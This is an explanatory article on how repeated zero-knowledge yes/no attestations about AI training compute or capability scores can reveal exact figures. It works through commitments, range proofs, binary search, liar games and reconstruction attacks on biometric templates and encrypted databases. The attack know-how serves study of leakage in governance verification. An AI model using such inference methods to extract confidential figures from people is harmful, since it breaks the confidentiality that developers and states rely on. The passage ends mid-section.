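# How repeated yes/no proofs about AI compute and capability can reveal exact figures

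## Threshold claims and what a perfect proof still reveals

A threshold attestation is a checkable statement that a secret figure lies above or below a stated number. In AI governance, the figure is usually the compute used to train a model, or the model's score on a test of a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The prover, typically an AI developer or a state, holds the figure and makes the claim. The verifier checks the claim and may also want to learn the figure. Cryptography allows the prover to show that the claim is true while keeping the figure hidden. One claim reveals little, but a series of them, against different thresholds or at different times, can narrow the figure down until the verifier practically knows it.

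### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable AI models cannot easily measure capability in advance. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Several laws therefore set a threshold in FLOP and attach duties to any model above it.

The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text of the AI Act, as of July 2026, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The Commission can adjust the threshold as technology changes. A model can also qualify through its results on benchmarks and other technical tests. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose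 AI obligations under the AI Act*, which also describes the 10^25 threshold as under review.

The American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (quoted in the legal news service JD Supra). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold long after its first training run. Developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on these two (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Proposals for international agreements also use compute thresholds. *How to Catch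 a GPU*, a 2026 survey of ways to enforce such agreements, defines a compute threshold as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of the EU threshold currently relies on developers' own reports. Developers could open their records to inspection, but the exact compute figure is valuable to competitors. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips, and outside estimates put the cost at $60–120 million. With those numbers, anyone can roughly estimate a rival's budget from its FLOP count. If Meta's run cost $100 million, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the same price per operation would cost about $2.6 billion. Comparing the FLOP count with the finished model's test results also shows how efficiently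 the rival trains.

States have further reasons for secrecy. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that verification through extensive transparency could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between competing states. An adversary who learned a state's exact score on a cyberattack test would know how strong a tool the state holds, or how far behind the state is.

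### One attestation, step by step

In an attestation that keeps the figure hidden, the prover commits to a number, the verifier names a threshold, and the prover shows that the number minus the threshold is not negative. For example, if the secret number is 6 and the threshold is 4, the difference is 2, so the prover can show that the number meets the threshold.

A commitment fixes the number without showing it, like a sealed envelope. In a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, the prover picks a random "blinding" number, here 5, computes 2^6 × 3^5, and publishes the remainder after division by 47, which is 42. The 42 alone does not reveal the 6, because other secrets can produce it too. For example, a secret of 3 with a blinding number of 10 also gives 42. With numbers this small, a dishonest prover could find that second pair and later claim the secret was 3.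 Real systems use numbers so large that no known method finds a second pair in any feasible time.

The verifier now names 4. Anyone can turn the commitment to 6 into a commitment to 6 − 4, without opening it, by dividing it by 2^4, or 16. The result is 32, because 32 × 16 leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 47.

The prover then uses a range proof to show that the number hidden in the 32 is not negative. It writes the difference in binary, 2 = 010, and commits to each digit separately. With blinding numbers of 11, 2 and 3, the three commitments are 4, 18 and 27. The prover shows that each committed digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. The verifier then checks that the digits, weighted 4, 2 and 1, add up to the hidden difference by confirming that 4^4 × 18^2 × 27 leaves a remainder of 32, which it does.

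Three binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 7. If the secret had been 3, the difference would have been −1, which is the same as 22 in this arithmetic because the powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 23 steps. Three binary digits can't represent 22, so the proof would have failed. The procedure for a real training run is the same but uses longer numbers, and 97 binary digits are enough for any total up to 10^29 FLOP. To show that a figure is at or below a threshold, the prover subtracts the figure from the threshold instead.

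### Getting the true number into the commitment

The range proof is about the committed number, and nothing so far stops a prover from committing to a false one. Two lines of work try to prevent this.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would derive the count from the training run. Before training, the developer publishes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's architecture, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, while devices on the auditor's side fingerprint the traffic between machines. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer reruns each one and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the result matches the fingerprints. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

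Policy claims build on these in-training proofs. The developer first commits to a bound, such as a maximum total FLOP. Each step proof adds that step's FLOP to a running counter and checks that the counter has not passed the bound. A variant that runs once, after training, could cover scores on a public benchmark. Compute is comparatively easy to police this way, because hidden compute requires a larger model, more data or more steps than declared, and each leaves traces. A developer that secretly trained on ten times the declared data would fail at least one of two random checks with 99% probability.

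As written, however, the design does not hide the total. The bound and the running counter are both public, so a verifier could read the FLOP count off the proof of the last step. The natural fix is to keep the counter inside a commitment and attach a range proof like the one above. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) already describes a system that discloses only coarse counters through commitments. Even then, the length of the run would stay public, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that an observer could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. Together, these allow a fair guess at the total.

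Most of this has not been built. The team measured one component, the slowdown from forcing chips to compute in an exactly repeatable way, at 1.6–8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The overall training overhead of 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the 36 months to a deployable proof of concept are both estimates. The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every step, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The riskiest gap is backpropagation, the part of each step that works out how to adjust the weights. As of June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign.

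Current zero-knowledge systems can prove a narrower set of claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists proofs that a committed model produced a given output, proofs of fine-tuning in which only a small add-on to the model changes, and audits of particular properties of training. One such audit certifies that a finished model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs the auditor chooses, and the work required does not grow with the number of training steps. This comes close to an attestation about a test score. But in *zkLLMPoT*'s (2026) version, the claimed value is part of the public statement, so the verifier learns the exact figure. A threshold version would have to move that value into a commitment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative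 "plan B" until they mature. Its first choice is to examine the evidence on computers cut off from any network.

The second line of work puts the counter next to the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that under ordinary bookkeeping, a developer with its own data centre could report that 80% of its compute serves users when the whole facility is training one model. In their design, a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure counts the FLOP that its chip performs. Whenever a chip sends data to another, a log goes with the data, listing the FLOP count of every chip that contributed. The receiving processor merges the logs and keeps the highest count for each source, which avoids double counting. If one chip does 2,000 FLOP, passes the result to a second that does 1,000, and gets it back, a simple running tally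 would reach 5,000, while the separate entries add up to the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes about 30 megabytes.

Data that leave the cluster can carry a signed receipt with the full log, from which a verifier would again learn the total. Petrie and colleagues describe a further step, in which the processors combine their records into a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" and withhold the exact value. The verifier would then have to trust the enclosure and the signature, whereas the cryptographic route relies mainly on mathematics.

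Chips already have usable counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses one built into Nvidia's processors to estimate how much of a fleet's arithmetic capacity is in use. This helps an owner measure its own machines, but it would not prevent the owner from misleading others. The signed FLOP receipt is still only a design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in frontier development, though retrofitted parts could arrive sooner.

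### What zero knowledge promises

Suppose all of this works, and the verifier holds a flawless proof about the true number. A zero-knowledge proof has a public statement and a hidden witness. In the small example, the statement is "this commitment holds a number that is at least 4", and the witness is the 6 and its blinding number.

In the version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, the formal guarantee is that a simulator exists for every verifier with feasible computing power, whatever prior information that verifier has. A simulator is a procedure that never sees the witness but produces transcripts the verifier cannot tell from real ones. For the range proof, the simulator invents digit commitments that multiply out to 32. It can fix the verifier's random challenges in advance and work backwards to replies that fit them. This requires only that the statement is true, so the verifier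 could have worked out anything it extracts from the real proof from the statement alone.

The promise thus covers the proof but not what the statement itself reveals. A verifier who accepts "at least 4" knows that the secret is not 0, 1, 2 or 3. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because an attestation has to convince the verifier that the statement is true. How much the verifier learns depends on what they already knew. If they already knew that the secret was at most 4, even a perfect proof reveals that it is exactly 4.

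Other leaks come from how people build and run a system, and engineers can reduce them. Software that skips zeros in the binary difference finishes sooner for some secrets than for others, so a verifier who times it can learn something about the secret. Faulty code might use the same blinding number twice. If the secret in the example rose from 6 to 7 and the blinding number stayed at 5, the new commitment would be 37, and dividing it by the old 42 gives 2^1 in this arithmetic, which reveals the increase of 1. Hardware can leak information through its power use or through a compromised network device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude side channels and compromised devices from their guarantee, and they claim zero knowledge only for proofs that follow one another within a single audit session. The discussion from here on assumes that none of these faults occurs, so the verifier learns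 only whether each statement is true.

### The running example

Suppose a verifier believes that a secret training run used between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four factors of ten in that range then has a probability of 25%, so the run is as likely to fall between 10^25 and 10^26 as between 10^28 and 10^29, although the second interval is a thousand times wider. The probabilities the verifier holds before receiving any answer are called the prior.

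Now the prover shows that the run exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The verifier rules out every value at or below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one again. The resulting posterior is zero for the two lower factors of ten and 50% for each of the two upper ones. The probability that the run lies between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 rises from 7.5% to 15%. An answer that halves a set of equally likely values, as this one does, reveals one bit, the unit of leakage used in the later sections.

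Other thresholds divide the range less evenly. At California's line of 10^26, a proof that the run is above leaves three factors of ten, each with a probability of one third. A proof that it is below leaves only one, so it reveals much more. This verifier would learn nothing from a proof that the run exceeded the EU's 10^25, because its prior had already ruled out anything lower.

The even prior is a simplification. Brookings, the US think tank, reports a worry that companies will stay just below the 10^26 line to escape California's law. A verifier who shares that worry assigns extra probability to values just under the line, so the answer "below 10^26" leaves them with a much narrower range of likely values than a whole factor of ten. Whatever the initial prior, the posterior after one attestation becomes the prior for the next.

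## Finding an exact figure by moving the threshold

A verifier who has learned that the run exceeded 10^27 FLOP can ask for a second attestation at a different threshold, and then a third. If the verifier may choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer, the fastest method is binary search, the procedure a computer uses to find an entry in a sorted list. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for the secret and repeats these steps:

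1. Ask whether the secret lies above the middle of the remaining range.
2. If it does, make the middle the new lower limit. If it doesn't, make the middle the new upper limit.
3. Stop when the range is narrow enough.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between two values is the square root of their product, so the midpoint between 10^25 and 10^29 is 10^27. If the run used 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the search goes as follows.

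| Question | Threshold (FLOP) | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | above | 10^27 to 10^29 | 100 |
| 2 | 10^28 | below | 10^27 to 10^28 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.16 × 10^27 | below | 1.00 to 3.16 × 10^27 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.78 × 10^27 | above | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10^27 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 2.37 × 10^27 | below | 1.78 to 2.37 × 10^27 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 2.05 × 10^27 | below | 1.78 to 2.05 × 10^27 | 1.15 |
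| 7 | 1.91 × 10^27 | above | 1.91 to 2.05 × 10^27 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.98 × 10^27 | above | 1.98 to 2.05 × 10^27 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 2.017 × 10^27 | below | 1.981 to 2.017 × 10^27 | 1.018 |
| 10 | 1.999 × 10^27 | above | 1.999 to 2.017 × 10^27 | 1.009 |

After ten answers, the verifier knows the figure to within 1%. After four, the remaining range is narrower than the range of public cost estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which differ by a factor of two.

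### How many questions a search needs

Each answer halves the range on the logarithmic scale. A range of W factors of ten therefore shrinks to W/2^n factors of ten after n answers, which in the running example is 4/2^n. Suppose the verifier wants the upper limit to exceed the lower one by at most a fraction r, such as 0.01 for 1%. The search can stop once W/2^n is no larger than log10(1 + r), so the number of questions is

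n = log2( W / log10(1 + r) ), rounded up.

With W = 4, a precision of 10% takes 7 questions, 1% takes 10 and 0.1% takes 14. Doubling the number of factors of ten in the starting range adds only one question. Finding the exact number of operations would take 97 questions, one for each binary digit in the range proof described earlier, but hardly anyone needs that much precision.

No set of yes/no questions can guarantee a result in fewer than ten answers. Dividing four factors of ten into ranges of 1% produces 926 ranges. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2^9 = 512 ranges, while ten can distinguish up to 2^10 = 1,024.

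The thresholds alone can also reveal the figure. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2020) studies an onlooker who sees every question but none of the answers. In a binary search, the thresholds converge on the true figure, so the onlooker can use the last one as an estimate. In the table, that threshold is within 0.1% of the true figure. A treaty body that published its questions and kept the answers confidential would therefore do very little to protect the figure. A verifier who asked about every step of a fixed grid would reveal nothing to the onlooker, but at 1% precision this would take 925 questions.

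### When some values are likelier than others

The verifier learns most from a threshold that splits the probability in half, so the middle of the range is the best first threshold only if the prior is even. Suppose the verifier gives the four factors of ten, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The best first threshold is 10^26, followed if necessary by 10^27 and 10^28. The verifier finds the right factor of ten in one question half the time, in two a quarter of the time and in three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. Starting at 10^27, the middle of the range, would always take two questions.

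That average equals the entropy of the prior, which is the average of log2(1/probability) over the possible values. In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) state that, in general, the best strategy needs on average at least as many questions as the entropy and at most one more, while a questioner who can ask only about thresholds needs at most two more than the entropy. A verifier with good intelligence about the secret therefore has fewer questions to ask.

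A legal threshold can be a poor one for such a verifier to test. Suppose the verifier suspects that the developer stayed just under California's line, so it puts half the probability between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 and spreads the other half evenly over the whole range. The best first threshold is then about 9.5 × 10^25, inside the suspected cluster. With the old first threshold of 10^27, the answer would be "below" 75% of the time.

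### A test score in nine answers

An exact test score is even easier to find than an exact compute figure, because a test has a limited number of possible results. A 500-item test scored by the number of correct answers has 501 possible scores, from 0 to 500. Nine yes/no answers are enough to identify the score, since they can distinguish 512 values, while eight can distinguish only 256.

Suppose a model got 337 items right on a test of cyberattack skill. The verifier asks whether the score is at least 250 (yes), 375 (no), 312 (yes), 343 (no), 327 (yes), 335 (yes), 339 (no), 337 (yes) and 338 (no), and so learns that it is exactly 337.

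The exact score is still only an estimate of the model's underlying ability, meaning the share of all such items it would get right. Another 500 items of equal difficulty would give a somewhat different result. At a 50% score, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points, so the underlying ability could easily be anywhere between 46% and 54%. In the example, six answers narrow the score to eight values, from 335 to 342, which span less than two percentage points. The verifier learns more from the last three answers about which items happened to be on the test than about what the model can do. A prover who wants to hide the model's ability has therefore given away most of that information after six answers.

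### When some answers are wrong

A sound proof never supports a false answer, but a weaker attestation, such as a developer's unproved declaration or a reading from a faulty counter, can. Mathematicians have studied searches in which some answers are false since Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed a guessing game in which the person answering may lie a limited number of times.

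Ulam asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and one million if one answer may be a lie. The answer is 20 without lies and 25 with one possible lie. Andrzej Pelc proved the second result, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof. Counting shows that 24 questions are too few. With q questions, each secret number can produce q + 1 different strings of answers: the truthful one, and one for each place where the lie could go. The strings for all the numbers have to fit among the 2^q possible strings, which leaves room for only 671,088 numbers with 24 questions and 1,290,555 with 25.

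In *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues worked out exactly how far a verifier can narrow a continuous range using only threshold questions. If at most one answer is false, the best strategy reduces the possible values to (q + 1)/2^q of the starting range after q questions. In the running example, 1% precision then takes 14 questions instead of 10. The remaining values may lie in separate pieces, but one more question is enough to leave a single interval. If up to two answers are false, the count rises to 18, plus up to two more questions to reach a single interval. For the 500-item test, the paper's bounds give 13 or 14 threshold questions if one answer may be false, compared with nine if every answer is true. The exact number is uncertain because plain threshold questions can't always match the theoretical minimum when a lie is allowed, as *On the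 Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) notes.

These numbers are low because a lie produces an unusual pattern in the later answers. Suppose the prover in the running example falsely answers "above" at 10^28. The verifier moves on to higher thresholds, and every truthful answer from then on is "below". In an honest search, "above" and "below" are equally likely each time, so eight "below" answers in a row would occur with probability 1 in 256. Dagan and colleagues' algorithm looks for such runs and goes back to recheck the suspicious answer. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would also correct a single lie, but would take 30 questions.

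Random errors lengthen a search more than a fixed number of lies does, because a longer search runs into more of them. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it yields 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). This is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds one of n equally likely values, with a probability of failure of at most δ, after an average of at most (log2 n + log2(1/δ) + 3)/(1 − H(p)) questions. For the 926 ranges in the running example and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 37 questions at an error rate of 10% and about 103 at 25%. A prover who added errors on purpose would therefore slow the search but not stop it.

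A constant error rate is often unrealistic, because mistakes are more likely when the threshold is close to the true value. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) allows for this. It describes a row of coins, sorted by their probability of landing heads, and the task is to find the point where that probability crosses a target such as 50%. Each coin stands for a threshold, and each toss stands for a question about it. Coins near the target are almost impossible to tell apart, so the searcher accepts any point where the probability is within a margin ε of the target. Karp and Kleinberg showed that the number of tosses needed for n coins grows in proportion to log(n)/ε². *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) estimates that Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms do worse, at any realistic size, than an ordinary binary search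 that repeats each question. Gretta and Price's improved algorithm needs about ln(n)/(2ε²) tosses for a target of 50%, ignoring smaller terms.

This model fits a capability test that draws 500 new items for every attestation. An AI model whose true ability equals the pass mark passes half the time, and more often if the mark is lowered. With 501 possible pass marks and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives roughly 310 answers. The verifier would then have a pass mark at which the AI passes 40–60% of the time. If the AI's true ability is near 50%, that mark is within about 0.6 percentage points of it. Repeated tests with new items therefore remove the protection that sampling error gives on a single test. The practical obstacle is that 310 attestations would use up 155,000 items.

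### Secrets rebuilt from yes/no answers elsewhere

No one has yet run such a search against a real compute attestation, but researchers have carried out similar attacks in two other fields.

Biometrics is one example. A face or fingerprint scanner turns each scan into a template, a string of numbers, and accepts a new scan if its template is close enough to the stored one. Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, in *Exploit the Leak*, analyse a system that stores n binary digits, tolerates up to ε mismatches and returns only "accept" or "reject". The attacker first needs a template that the system accepts, and finding one by blind guessing can take around 2^(n−ε) attempts. Starting from that template, an earlier method called the centre search attack recovers the stored one in at most n + 2ε queries. The attacker flips one digit after another until one more mismatch would cause a rejection.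 Flipping any other digit then reveals whether it was right, because the system rejects the template if the flip created a mismatch and accepts it if the flip repaired one. For 256 digits and a tolerance of 64, finding an accepted template by blind guessing could take about 2^192 attempts, but the centre search then needs at most 384 queries.

Newer attacks target more realistic systems. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds a template the server stores only in protected form, and then a picture of the face. The attacker can submit any template, sees only whether it matched, and infers the system's threshold from its false match rate. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reports an attack that uses yes/no answers and needs fewer login attempts. This result held for every combination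 of benchmark and decision rule in the paper's experiments.

A compute figure is easier to recover than a face template. The hard part of the biometric attack is finding the first accepted template among a vast number of unordered possibilities. Compute figures have an order, so even the first threshold answer can rule out half of the possible values.

The other field is encrypted databases. A hospital might store encrypted patient records on an outside server and request those of everyone aged 30 to 40. The server's operator can't see the ages or the limits of the query, but in most practical systems can see which encrypted records the server sends back. Each query thus gives the operator a yes/no answer for every record on whether the patient's age is in the unknown range.

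That is enough to recover the ages. In 2016, Kellaris, Kollios, Nissim and O'Neill published an attack that needs about 75,000 random queries on average when there are 125 possible ages. Lacharité, Minaud and Paterson cut this to about 830 in *Improved Reconstruction Attacks on Encrypted Data Using Range Query Leakage*. Their attack groups together records that have been returned by exactly the same queries so far. Each new query can split a group, until every group holds a single age and the overlaps between queries reveal the order of the ages. The attack assumes that every age occurs at least once, and it can't distinguish the list from its mirror image. For an attacker who also sees where the returned records rank by age and has general statistics on patients' ages, 25 queries were enough to place most records within five years of the true age.

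A larger range of possible values gives little protection if the attacker accepts an approximate answer. Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reconstruct*, tested an attack on simulated data with a million possible values. Exact recovery by the 2016 method would have taken about 10^26 queries, but their attack placed almost all records within 5% after 500 random queries. On real data, with public statistics as a guide, 50 queries revealed the first two digits of most US ZIP codes, and 100 queries placed most public-sector salaries within $10,000.

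Even a proof that exact recovery is impossible may offer little protection. In *Data Recovery on Encrypted Databases With k-Nearest Neighbor Query Leakage*, Kornaropoulos, Papamanthou and Tamassia studied queries that return the records closest to a hidden point. They proved that if the server sees the returned records in no particular order, infinitely many databases fit the evidence. But those databases all resemble one another, and in tests on a politician's location history, their attacks recovered the values with errors between 0.003% and 2.9%. Some attacks required hundreds of millions of queries.

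The most recent work uses only how often each record comes back. If all ranges of ages from 1 to 125 are equally likely, a query covers the middle age of 63 about half the time and the age of 1 less than 2% of the time. A server that knows how users tend to pick their ranges can match each record's frequency to an age. *How Query Distribution Knowledge Breaks Multidimensional Encrypted Range Queries, With Guarantees* (Blackley, Moyer and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to data with several dimensions, such as locations. It also proves that, whatever the pattern of queries, what the server sees fits some possible databases better than others.

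### When the verifier cannot choose the thresholds

Probably no state would sign a treaty that lets a verifier pick thresholds at will, and this matters a great deal for the speed of the search. But the server in the database attacks had no control over the queries either, and the answers to questions other people asked for their own reasons still revealed the data when combined.

Thresholds for AI will move for ordinary reasons too, as the EU's 10^25 line may after its current review. Suppose n thresholds fall at random on the logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^29, and the verifier learns the answer to each. On average, the remaining range is 8/(n + 2) factors of ten. Ten random thresholds leave about two thirds of a factor of ten, so the upper limit is about 4.6 times the lower one. Ten thresholds chosen to halve the remaining range each time leave limits less than 1% apart. Narrowing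 the gap to 1% with random thresholds would take around 1,850 of them. Most of the danger therefore disappears as long as the thresholds have nothing to do with the secret.

In practice, the thresholds will probably be related to the secret figure. Lawmakers who want to cover only the most capable models have to keep the threshold near the size of the largest training runs, whose exact sizes are also the most sensitive. If ten random thresholds all fall within the same factor of ten as the secret, the remaining range averages a factor of about 1.5. A verifier with a say in each revision could narrow the range further by proposing a threshold that looks reasonable and also splits the remaining range. At one revision a year, however, five answers would take five years, and by then the size of an old training run may no longer be very useful to know.

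Several verifiers who share their answers don't have to wait. Suppose five states are each allowed one question about the same run. If each sees the earlier answers before choosing its threshold, together they reach the same factor of 1.33 that a single verifier gets from five questions. If they must all ask at the same time, their best option is to space the thresholds evenly, which leaves a factor of 4.6.

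This can also happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the developer of the 2 × 10^27 run proves to the EU that the run is above 10^25 and to California that it is above 10^26. The developer then proves to an insurer that the run exceeded 10^27, and to a treaty body that it stayed below 3 × 10^27. Each request is reasonable on its own, but anyone who sees all four answers knows the figure to within a factor of three.

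## Finding an exact figure by repeating one threshold over time

Repeated proofs against a fixed threshold can reveal an exact figure if the figure crosses the threshold over time. Suppose a website asks a visitor every day whether they are at least 18, and the visitor answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a use that the digital rights group EFF describes. If the answer is "no" on 3 March 2026 and "yes" on 4 March, the visitor was born on 4 March 2008. The two answers reveal this even though both proofs worked correctly. Everyone ages at the same known rate, so the date someone turns 18 determines their age on every other date.

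The Danish Agency for Digital Government describes a digital wallet that issues many single-use age attestations, so that two websites comparing their records can't tell that two proofs came from the same visitor. An AI developer lacks this defence because a treaty body always knows whose compute it is asking about.

### A growing total

Training compute grows less predictably than age, but it grows fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose a developer's training total (all the compute it has ever used for training) grows smoothly at that rate, and a verifier checks once a month whether the total exceeds 10^27 FLOP.

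In one month, the total grows by a factor of 5^(1/12), or 1.14. When the answer first changes from "below" to "above", the total is at most 1.14 × 10^27, because it was no more than 10^27 a month earlier. The verifier then knows the total to within 14%. With quarterly checks, the verifier knows it to within 50%, and with yearly checks, to within a factor of five. In general, for a threshold T, a yearly growth factor g and checks Δ years apart, the total at the first "above" lies between T and T × g^Δ.

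Repeating one threshold works because growth has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If a total starts at C and grows 14% a month, asking whether it has passed 10^27 after t months is the same as asking whether C was above 10^27 / 1.14^t. Relative to C, the fixed threshold falls by about 12% a month.

In the running example, suppose the secret is the developer's total at the first check, with the same even prior from 10^25 to 10^29. If the total starts below 10^27, it crosses the threshold within 35 months, and the time of the crossing reveals the starting figure to within 14%. If it starts above 10^27, every answer is "above" because the total never falls, so the answers after the first reveal nothing. A verifier free to choose thresholds could reach 14% with seven questions in a single day, so the fixed threshold is slower and works only half the time.

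Most of the information arrives in one answer. Suppose the total is still below the threshold after 12 months of growth and above it after 13. The 13 "below" answers, counting the one at the start, narrow the starting figure from a range of four factors of ten to a range of 1.3, which gives 1.6 bits. The single "above" answer gives another 4.5 bits. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) distinguishes between measuring leakage over all the ways a system could run, which helps people decide whether to run it, and measuring leakage for the run in progress, which helps them decide whether to stop it. A developer tracking its own leakage with the second kind of measure would see only a small loss until the total crossed the threshold, and by then it would be too late to prevent the larger loss by stopping.

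The 14% figure holds only if growth is smooth. Some laws apply to single models, so the relevant figure may be the compute used in the developer's largest training run, which grows in jumps. If one new model raises that figure from 4 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27, the verifier learns a date and a lower limit from the change of answer, but no reliable upper limit.

### Estimating earlier and later values

Once the verifier knows the total on one date, it can calculate the total on other dates from the growth rate. If the total grows fivefold each year and is 1.00 to 1.14 × 10^27 today, it was 2.0 to 2.3 × 10^26 a year ago and will be 5.0 to 5.7 × 10^27 a year from now.

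These estimates get worse with distance from the crossing because the growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year for the industry trend. With that interval, next year's total could be from 4.0 to 7.0 × 10^27, and the total in two years from 1.6 to 4.2 × 10^28. Growth in compute could also slow after around 2027, unless developers make up for it with more chips. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months by around then, after which longer runs stop making economic sense.

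An individual developer may also grow faster or slower than the industry, which outsiders can partly correct for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. These rates don't translate directly into training FLOP, because developers also spend money on serving users and a dollar buys more computing each year. They still help a verifier choose between growth factors of, say, three and six.

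A second threshold lets the verifier measure the growth rate directly. If the total first exceeds 10^27 at one check and first exceeds 10^28 at a check 17 months later, the actual crossings were 16 to 18 months apart. The total therefore grew by an average factor of 4.6 to 5.6 per year.

Within a single training run, the verifier hardly needs an outside estimate, because the same chips running at a steady speed add about the same amount of compute each day. Suppose the run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP from the binary search lasts 100 days, and the developer proves every evening whether the running count has passed 10^27. The answer is "below" on day 50 and "above" on day 51. At a steady speed, the whole run must total between 100/51 and 100/50 times the threshold, or 1.96 to 2.00 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly as precise as nine thresholds chosen by binary search. The verifier only needs to know when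 the run started and ended, and the proof system of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leaves the length of the run public.

### Counting the possible histories

The number of possible answer sequences limits how much a programme of checks can reveal in total. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves that if the answers contain no randomness, the maximum leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences the questioner could see.

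If a total only rises, repeated checks against one threshold can produce few different histories of answers. Sixty monthly checks give from 0 to 60 "below" answers, and all the answers after those are "above". That makes 61 possible histories, or 5.9 bits.

With several thresholds, a history consists of the checks and the crossings in the order in which they happen. If there are T checks and m thresholds, there are T + m events in the row, and choosing which m of them are crossings fixes the history. The number of histories is therefore

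C(T + m, m) = (T + m)! / (T! × m!).

With three thresholds and 60 checks, there are C(63, 3) = 39,711 possible histories, or 15.3 bits. If the checks continue for ten years instead of five, the limit rises to 6.9 bits with one threshold and 18.2 with three, so doubling the time adds about one bit per threshold.

A well-informed verifier learns less than these maximums. If it already knew that the crossing would occur in one of three equally likely months, learning the exact month would provide only log2(3), or about 1.6, bits of information.

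A figure that can also fall allows many more histories, because each fall below the threshold lets the figure cross it again, and each crossing gives the verifier another dated value. Even if the figure can rise above a single threshold only once and drop back only once, 60 checks allow 1,831 histories, or 10.8 bits. Mestel analyses a similar case, in which one user of a shared machine chooses when to start and stop using it while another user watches. If the figure can move freely from month to month, each of the 60 answers can be "above" or "below", giving 2^60 histories, or 60 bits. With three thresholds, the limit is 120 bits.

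Mestel proves that for any system with a finite number of internal states and no randomness, maximum leakage always grows either with the logarithm of time, as for a total that only rises, or in proportion to time, as for a figure that moves freely. Mestel calls the first pattern "safe" and the second "dangerous", but adds that the label "safe" won't suit every situation. It suits a cryptographic key of hundreds of bits much better than a compute total, because six or seven bits are enough to locate the total within 14%.

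### Rolling totals

A regulator might prefer to limit the compute a developer used in the past 12 months, so that old training runs stop counting. Unlike a lifetime total, this rolling total can fall, and successive 12-month windows overlap in a way that reveals how much compute the developer used in individual months.

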